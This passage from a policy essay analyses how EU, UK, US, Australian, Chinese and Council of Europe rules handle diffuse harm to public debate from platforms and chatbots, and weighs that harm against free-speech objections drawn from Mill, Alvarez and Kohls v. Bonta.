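The Commission has closed two DSA cases against TikTok without a fine, after the company made binding promises. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme in the EU that gave people points for watching videos. In December 2025 it agreed to improve its public records of advertisements.

In a third case, the Commission issued a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026 that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the law. The feed shows people more of whatever they interact with. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, endless exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports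 that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences and to stop basing recommendations on viewing time. TikTok rejects the findings as inaccurate and can respond before a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual revenue.

The harm comes from repetition, as it does for the victims of Parfit's torturers, so the Commission doesn't have to show that any one video was illegal or hurt a particular person. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a large platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). However, the people harmed are still individual users. In Smuha's terms this is collective harm, and the finding is about mental health, not civic discourse.

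The TikTok case that concerns an election has moved much more slowly. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, and Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. Romanian authorities had sent the Commission classified documents about disinformation campaigns on TikTok, allegedly amplified by networks of automated accounts. The Commission opened a case that month. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 8 October 2026 that officials were still asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence. TikTok has said that it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024.

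To win this case, the Commission only has to show that TikTok failed to assess or reduce the risk, not that it changed the election result. Detecting a small shift in votes would take an impractically large experiment. Even so, the Commission has been gathering evidence for almost two years, though the delay may have unrelated causes, such as the classified documents. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading account checkmarks, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers, not for damage to public debate as such.

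### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). The Commission classified it as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The decision is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU.

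However, many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is still unclear whether the DSA's strictest duties cover these ordinary chats. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. If it doesn't, ordinary chats might not be covered by either law, because the Code of Practice applies to AI models and not to the products built on them. The Code does require developers to consider how their models work inside products, which narrows the gap.

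Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest how the DSA could cover part of the damage to the public record. OpenAI must consider fundamental rights, including a varied press, so its assessment should include how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to study whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. It is less clear whether a programming forum or an encyclopedia counts as part of the press. The Commission put Reddit, where people answer one another's questions, under the same rules on the same day as ChatGPT. But each company assesses only the risks from its own service, so Reddit isn't responsible for assessing how ChatGPT affects it, and OpenAI might not think it has to assess that effect either.

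A threshold based on user numbers can also miss diffuse harm. If ten chatbots each had 40 million monthly users in the EU, they could together serve most of the population, yet none would have to assess its effect on elections. The DSA adds up small effects within one company's service but not across companies.

### Do cumulative risks still fall between these laws?

The National Board of Trade Sweden, a government agency, argued in April 2026 that these laws leave a gap. In its example, one recommendation does no harm, but a million recommendations that push a population in the same direction might. The agency groups the effects into changes in the information people receive, how they interpret it and what they choose to do. All three can come from products that are lawful and work as intended. Product safety law covers defects, the AI Act's ban covers manipulation, and in the agency's view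 the DSA mainly covers illegal content.

This claim is too strong as a description of what the laws cover. The AI Act's definition includes society as a whole, and the DSA covers civic discourse and elections without requiring anything illegal. The agency concedes the point about the DSA in a footnote and says the weakness lies in enforcement. It also states that the duties on general-purpose models don't address influence on users, although the Code had made harmful manipulation a risk that must be assessed nine months earlier. Seven months after the report came out, the Commission's finding against TikTok dealt with the cumulative effect of repeated videos, most of which may be lawful.

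The report's claim about enforcement is better supported. Neither the DSA nor the Code specifies how much public debate must erode before a company has to act, or what a regulator should measure. The report is only partly right that no authority has a clear mandate to manage long-term effects on society, since the Commission enforces both the DSA's strictest duties and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

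According to the report, a recommendation algorithm maximises something explicit, such as viewing time, which an auditor can find and a regulator can order the company to change. But a language model's behaviour mostly emerges from training on people's preferences, so it may learn to confirm what users already believe even if no engineer set that as a goal. If the Commission found that a chatbot made public debate too uniform, there would be no explicit goal like viewing time that it could order the company to drop. The agency thinks the main danger from such models is that they present uncertain or contested knowledge as settled, which resembles the problem of the chatbot that gives everyone much the same answer.

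The agency wants the Commission to treat the design of recommendation and engagement systems as a core systemic risk under the DSA, and doesn't ask for a new law. It also suggests assessing a product's effects on behaviour before launch and giving regulators access to companies' data. It compares this approach with chemicals regulation, where early EU laws dealt with one substance at a time and later ones covered repeated exposure to many. It accepts that any new measure needs an impact assessment showing that officials can monitor, measure and verify its effects. That would be very hard to show for effects on shared knowledge and public debate.

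### Europe's treaty and China's filing system

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation whose court decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 5 comes closer than any EU law to naming public debate as something to protect. It requires governments to take measures that seek to protect people's "fair access to and participation in public debate" and their ability to form opinions freely. However, the treaty binds governments, which can choose how to deal with private companies. Its article on remedies covers violations of human rights, so it gives no right to a remedy to someone who complains only that public debate has got worse. The treaty also has no court of its own.

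China regulates influence on the public much more directly. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on generative AI, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state's internet regulator. These duties apply even if no one has been harmed. The 2023 rules also require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

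China's rules include a measurable standard, which the European ones lack. A 2024 technical document required companies to test a chatbot on at least 1,000 questions, with at least 90 percent of the answers acceptable. Such a test is possible because officials decide beforehand which answers are unacceptable. The Swedish report rates China's capacity to deal with collective effects as high and the EU's as limited, but adds that China's system lacks individual freedoms and due process, and allows the state to manipulate people. China's rules also protect agreement more than accuracy, as in the country where everyone believes one official newspaper.

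### When companies define the risk

The table compares these rules with SB 53:

| Rule | Who must act | Harm it covers | Who decides which risks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large AI developers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, in one incident | Legislators |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced models | Negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole | The developer, apart from the four mandatory risks |
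| DSA | Services with at least 45 million EU users | Four groups of risk, including effects on civic discourse and elections | The company, within the four groups, and then the Commission |
| Council of Europe treaty | Governments | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each government |
| China's rules | Services that can shape public opinion | Content the state considers harmful | The state |

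The European rules cover far more than SB 53, but their duties are much vaguer. A lawyer can tell a developer fairly precisely which incidents SB 53 covers, but not what counts as a "negative effect on civic discourse", because people disagree about what healthy public debate looks like. Legislators have mostly left this question to the companies, whose products may be causing the problem.

One advantage of this arrangement is that companies know their own systems best, and Shavell's analysis supports giving a decision to whoever knows more about the risk. But it also gives companies a reason to be vague. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the "rabbit hole" problems in its own risk assessments, and that the Commission then found it had failed to analyse them properly or protect users. A company that describes a risk in detail gives regulators a list of things to investigate.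 It may be safer to describe the risk in general terms and call existing measures sufficient, much as companies reuse standard paragraphs about AI in their SEC filings.

The Commission can issue guidelines to make the duties more precise. Its 2024 election guidelines recommend that platforms direct people to official voting information, label AI-generated images and videos, and review their own performance after the vote. Some of these steps are easy to check. For example, a regulator could count how often a chatbot links to the electoral authority when someone asks about a deadline. The guidelines work because official voting information exists, so the same approach would not suit most political questions, which have no official answer.

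Researchers with access to companies' data could also correct the companies' own accounts, if the companies cooperate. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers, and in October 2025 it made a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access too difficult. Publication is also slow. The first group of companies had to complete their assessments by August 2023, and the public saw them about fifteen months later. On the same timetable, OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT's effects on elections and the press would be published in spring 2028.

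## Free speech and the case for keeping a harm requirement

A regulator who protects public debate eventually has to judge what people say to one another, and this can damage the shared knowledge the rules are meant to protect. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that the state should punish words only when they threaten to harm someone, partly because of what people lose when an opinion is suppressed. They lose the chance to correct a mistake if the opinion is true, and the clearer view of the truth "produced by its collision with error" if it is false. Most often, he thought, each side holds part of the truth.

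Facebook made a mistake of this kind in February 2021, when, after consulting health authorities, it began removing posts that claimed the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. It reversed the policy in May, when prominent scientists were calling for a proper investigation of a laboratory origin. A government that had made the same judgment could have enforced it with fines.

Even a careful censor removes many true claims. Suppose 1,000 disputed claims circulate and 100 of them are false. A censor who catches 90 percent of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the true ones suppresses 90 false claims and 45 true ones, so a third of the suppressed claims are true. Early in an epidemic, when experts know less, the censor might wrongly reject 20 percent of the true claims, which would suppress 180 of them along with the 90 false ones. Such mistakes are hard to find afterwards, because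 the people who would have pointed them out can't speak.

Mill held that anyone may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish a person who makes the same claim to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. This harm threshold depends on what the words are likely to cause in that place and at that moment, so no official has to decide whether corn dealers really starve the poor.

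Mill's argument applies less well to deliberate lies, because he was defending opinions, and a person who knowingly publishes the wrong election date contributes little to anyone's understanding. Free debate also does not reliably expose errors. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying. Mill himself called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. His case depends only on the weaker claim that officials with the power to punish would usually do worse than free debate.

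Mill also feared that people would hold true opinions as "dead dogma", without knowing the reasons for them. If a country took all its answers from one good chatbot, its people could come to hold opinions this way without any censorship. Mill would probably have worried about this but still opposed letting the state correct it by force.

### A false medal

American courts have turned a similar idea into law. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, introduced himself at a meeting as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the military. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to lie about receiving a military decoration, even if the lie gained the speaker nothing and harmed nobody.

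The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, found no general exception to free speech for false statements. Laws against perjury, fraud and defamation punish lies, but they require something more than falsity, such as a loss to a victim. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, used a less demanding test and reached the same result. He noted that most laws against lying require a specific harm to identifiable victims or apply only where such harm is especially likely.

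In *Alvarez*, the government argued that false claims to medals dilute the value of real ones, and Justice Samuel Alito accepted this in his dissent. The harm is diffuse, since one lie does almost nothing to the reputation of the Medal of Honor but thousands might damage it. Kennedy replied that the government had no evidence that such lies had changed the public's view of medals, and that it could publish a list of recipients instead. Anyone who wants to restrict speech to protect shared knowledge would have to answer both objections.

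In 2013 Congress passed a new version of the Stolen Valor Act, which applies only to people who lie about a medal to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. Its threshold is based on the liar's gain, much like the disgorgement the Supreme Court approved in *Sripetch*.

The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out that the justices in *Alvarez* ruled only that falsity alone doesn't remove First Amendment protection (The Washington Times, 2024). Protecting lies as strongly as true speech would go further than that ruling.

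Breyer also worried that laws against falsehood silence people who are telling the truth. Suppose a commentator is 95 percent sure of a claim, would gain $100 by publishing it, and would be fined $10,000 if it turned out to be false. Her expected fine is $500, so she stays silent even though the claim is very probably true. Legislators can avoid this by punishing only people who know that a statement is false, but such a law would not apply to most people who spread a rumour, because they believe it.

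### California's deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws against deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people or events) in elections. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

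California's AB 2839 covered realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the election result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in preventing this. The law failed because California could have protected elections with less restriction of speech. It also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. It required only that harm be "reasonably likely", a standard he called speculative. Its worst departure from older speech law, in his view, was that an "almost boundless" group of people could sue.

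This last objection is serious for anyone who wants to regulate diffuse harm. When a loss is spread thinly, nobody finds it worth suing over, and one solution is to let anyone sue. Mendez saw that solution as the main danger, because political opponents could use lawsuits to silence one another. A law enforced only by a public agency would avoid that problem, though it would give officials more power.

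He suggested narrower laws. California could ban false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or lies that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could let only harmed candidates sue. It could also rely on fact-checking, and he cited evidence that Community Notes, a system in which users of X correct one another's posts, and X's chatbot Grok already do this on a large scale. But a country that relies on a chatbot to expose election lies needs it to be accurate, and chatbots gave many wrong answers about voting in October 2026.

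The ruling doesn't settle whether an even-handed law against deepfakes would survive, because favouring some viewpoints would have doomed this one anyway.

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 too, ruling that federal law overrides the entire statute (Adams, 2025, *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*). That federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. In their March 2026 answer, the challengers defended the Section 230 ruling and argued that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

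### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Kohls's video was one person's speech, made with an AI tool. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer is anybody's speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered this question in a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. Conway said she wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive information. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision.

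The Supreme Court came closest to the subject in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where a majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A chatbot developer could argue that training a model to prefer some answers is a similar choice. A plaintiff could reply that nobody chose the particular sentence that did the damage.

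The argument from users' rights matters more for shared knowledge, because it holds even if a machine has no rights and its developer intended no message. Under the cap that Acemoglu and colleagues propose, a regulator would add noise to an AI's recommendations. If courts accept that users have a right to receive a chatbot's answers, the state would be deliberately making lawful information less accurate, which is hard to reconcile with Mill or *Alvarez*. Lawsuits over individual harm are in a stronger position, since Conway let the mother's main claims proceed without deciding whether the output was speech.

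### A knowing lie and a riot

Britain has combined a low harm threshold with a strict test of the speaker's state of mind. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience.

On 29 July 2024, a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, in northern England. Within hours, posts falsely claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". Riots followed, and crowds attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) concluded that online activity had played a key part in the riots, and that recommendation algorithms had amplified false and hateful posts.

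The police arrested one X user for the new offence over the false story but didn't charge them because of a lack of evidence. The harm was severe, so the "non-trivial" harm threshold wasn't the obstacle. Most people who shared the story probably believed it. The wording about the audience may create a second gap, since the people in danger were Muslims and asylum seekers, who might never have seen the posts.

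The committee called the offence vaguely worded and hard to implement. X had asked Ofcom, the regulator, for clear examples, but Ofcom declined because it feared that platforms would apply them too crudely. The committee also found that the Act would have made little difference to the misleading content behind the riots even if it had been fully in force. Parliament had dropped duties on content that is "legal but harmful" to adults after objections about free speech, and Ofcom's safety codes don't treat misinformation as a harm in itself.

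The committee wanted platforms to assess the risks of such content and to show people less of anything fact-checkers had found false. Yet one of its own principles was that neither government nor companies should be arbiters of truth. Relying on fact-checkers eases this conflict but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose them. The committee also conceded that researchers struggle to establish clear causal links between recommendations and harm.

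The government rejected the main proposals in October 2025. According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), it said that the Act already covers AI-generated content, although Ofcom had told the committee that the legal position was "not entirely clear". PoliticsHome's *More Southport Style Attacks Without Action on Misinformation, Warns Committee* reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called the government complacent. In 2026 the committee asked ministers to reconsider.

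Ofcom's advisers have since moved in the other direction. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which the Act created to advise on false information, wrote in October that misinformation can't be eliminated without ending an open society. It suggested that overreaction may be a greater threat than the falsehoods. The committee preferred work on specific problems that affect specific people, such as fraud and foreign interference. This approach is close to a harm requirement with a victim test, and it would leave out most of the damage to shared knowledge.

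### Australia's serious harm test

Australia came closest to a harm threshold that covers society as a whole. Its government published a draft misinformation law in June 2023 and received 2,418 public submissions, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 14, 2024-25*. Some, including the Law Council's, raised concerns about freedom of expression. The government introduced a revised bill in September 2024.

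Under the Parliament of Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2024), misinformation was content that was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. The bill listed six kinds of serious harm:

- harm to the operation or integrity of an election or referendum;
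- harm to public health, including to the effectiveness of preventive measures;
- vilification of a group;
- deliberate physical injury to a person;
- imminent damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of emergency services;
- imminent harm to the economy, including to confidence in banks or financial markets.

The harm also had to have significant and far-reaching consequences for the community, or severe consequences for an individual. This wording does not require the harm to come from a single event, and "contribute to" allows for many small causes. The threshold was unusually well designed compared with other laws, which make diffuse harm hard to address.

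The bill would have required platforms to assess and manage the risks from such content, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue, according to The Daily Aus' *Federal Government decides to abandon misinformation bill*. The bill exempted professional news, parody and satire, and it mostly regulated platforms' systems instead of ordering them to remove particular posts.

The objections were mainly about who would judge what is false. The Australian Greens, who want stricter control of platforms, complained that broad definitions would let social media companies decide what is true. They also objected that the definition of misinformation went beyond matters of fact. A slanted but sincere argument against a vaccination campaign could be "misleading" and make the campaign less effective. A company facing a fine of 5 percent of its revenue has good reason to hide such an argument.

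Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* passed the lower house in November 2024, but neither the main opposition nor the Greens would support it in the Senate. The government withdrew it later that month, saying there was no path to passing it. In a statement, the minister blamed the opposition for partisanship and said that 80 percent of Australians wanted action. Australia has since turned to a bill that would give platforms a "digital duty of care" and protect users from seriously harmful material. A Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee report covered that bill in November 2026.

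| Rule | Test for the statement | Harm or gain required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stolen Valor Act, 2005 | False claim to a medal | None | Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 |
| US Stolen Valor Act, 2013 | Fraudulent claim to certain medals | Intent to obtain a tangible benefit | In force |
| California's AB 2839 | Realistic fake about an election | Likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in the result | Federal judge struck it down in 2025 |
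| Britain's false communications offence | False, and the sender knows it | Intent to cause non-trivial harm to the audience | In force, hard to apply |
| Australia's 2024 bill | Reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive | Likely contribution to serious harm, including to elections and public health | Government withdrew it |

Both rules that remain in force require proof of what the speaker intended. A court ended one of the rules that protected elections as such, and the other failed for lack of votes in parliament.

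### Husovec's red line

Although it does not list forbidden falsehoods, the DSA expects the largest platforms to reduce risks to civic discourse, including risks from lawful disinformation. Critics have said this makes the European Commission a Ministry of Truth. Husovec (2024), in *The Digital Services Act's red line*, argues that the law gives the Commission no such power.

He argues that platforms must assess a very wide range of risks, but that the measures the Commission can demand are narrower. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, only a law can restrict expression, and the DSA doesn't authorise the Commission to make rules about content. National parliaments and EU legislators decide what is illegal. Showing that a restriction was proportionate wouldn't help the Commission, because the wrong institution would still have imposed it.

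The Commission can therefore demand measures aimed at particular content only if that content is already illegal, such as war propaganda in countries that ban it. It could then set removal targets. For lawful falsehoods, such as the claim that the earth is flat, its measures must be neutral about content. It could require platforms to slow any post that spreads unusually fast, or to give users more control over their feeds, but it couldn't order them to hide pro-Russian opinions. An officially declared crisis would let it act faster but would not widen its powers. Companies can still ban lawful falsehoods under their own terms.

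This shifts the question from how much harm a statement does to who may forbid it. It fits diffuse harm fairly well, since neutral measures don't require a victim or a finding that any statement is false. The weak point is deciding which measures count as neutral. Husovec includes labelling and fact-checking, although he grants that a fact-check restricts someone's expression to some degree. A fact-check responds to a post's content, so it is hard to see how an order to fact-check could be wholly neutral. The Commission could also informally pressure companies to do what it can't require.

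### Rules that judge no statement

Legislators could regulate the systems that produce and spread statements rather than the statements themselves. Such rules avoid Mill's objection to a state that decides what is true, but some still restrict speech or force people to speak.

**Design rules** control how a product works, whatever it displays. An order to stop basing recommendations on viewing time, for example, applies to every video. In the United States, such an order might still face a challenge based on *Moody*, and the courts have split over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's use of online services. The trade association NetChoice has challenged the law since 2022, and the case has gone through two rounds of injunctions and appeals (DLA Piper, *The Ninth Circuit's Latest CAADCA Ruling*, 2026). In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived some of the law's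 rules, including age estimation and strict default privacy settings (Holland & Knight, 2026). It kept the limits on data use and manipulative design blocked because they don't clearly describe what they prohibit (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Affirms Injunction In Part In Children's Online Privacy Act Challenge*, 2026).

The part of that law most like the DSA fared worst in court. It required companies to write assessments of how their services might harm children, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that this probably violated the First Amendment. NetChoice describes the requirement as compelled speech that turns companies into censors. An American law requiring OpenAI to assess its effect on civic discourse would probably meet the same objection, because the company would have to state an opinion on which lawful content damages that discourse.

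Provenance labels tell people that AI made something, and they apply equally to true and false content. But requiring a visible label compels speech. In the Kohls case, Mendez found that a disclaimer large enough to satisfy California's law would fill the screen in many videos and "would kill the joke". Hidden markers are easier to defend. A separate 2024 California law requires large AI companies to embed a marker in images, video and audio identifying the system that made the file. Labels would do little about the chatbot, because its users know they are talking to an AI.

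Independent researchers restrict nobody when they audit a public chatbot by asking it questions and publishing the answers. The difficulty comes when the state acts on the results. An auditor can check answers about voting deadlines against the official dates, but to find political slant, the auditor has to decide what counts as neutral. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and his order named specific ideas, such as critical race theory, as examples of bias. The order affects government purchases, not what companies may sell to others, but it shows how quickly a test for neutrality can become a dispute about whose politics is neutral.

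Access to data raises fewer speech problems because researchers look at records that the company already keeps, but it raises concerns about users' privacy and trade secrets. US courts have been stricter when a law requires companies to write reports about contested categories. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made social media companies explain how they handle hate speech and disinformation.

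Paying for public knowledge restricts speech least. Mill's harm principle limits the use of force against individuals, but he wanted the state to spread information, as "a central depository, and active circulator and diffuser" of what people had learned from many experiments. He also insisted that state schools be only one option among many, because he feared a single system would make people alike. The same caution applies to a national archive, which should be one source among many.

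If the money came from a special levy on a few large AI companies, courts could strike the levy down if they treat chatbot answers as speech. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. General taxation would avoid this problem. Governments can also withdraw money from institutions they dislike. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion for public broadcasting, after the president accused the broadcasters of bias.

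### Who remains unpersuaded

Some defenders of free speech doubt that the problem is large enough to need such regulation. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, told the House of Commons committee that its questions assumed far more harm from misinformation and algorithms than the evidence shows. The near-zero effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion gives that view some support. Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) objects to the terms "misinformation" and "disinformation" themselves, calling them broad and highly subjective. That objection also applies to most of the DSA's terms, but hardly to a measure such as the number of Wikipedia editors. Belanger quotes the First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff, who praised the 2024 injunction in the Kohls case for recognising that government regulation isn't the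 right answer to deepfakes.

Others think that neutral rules are too weak. The fact-checking charity Full Fact says in *Our policy calls* that the Online Safety Act contains no credible plan for misinformation, and that the public and democracy are exposed. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, finds that "no-one is happy" after the Act's first three years. Its supporters complain of slow and timid enforcement, while its critics complain that platforms remove too much and that small, harmless forums suffer. A law meant to protect shared knowledge risks the same effects the critics describe, and small forums are part of what it would be protecting.

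Neutral rules are also slow, and the false story about Southport spread within hours. Releasing more official information might have helped without restricting anyone's speech. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee found that the lack of such information after the murders had "created a vacuum" in which false stories could grow. The police had said that the name was wrong, but laws that protect young suspects and fair trials limited what else they could publish.
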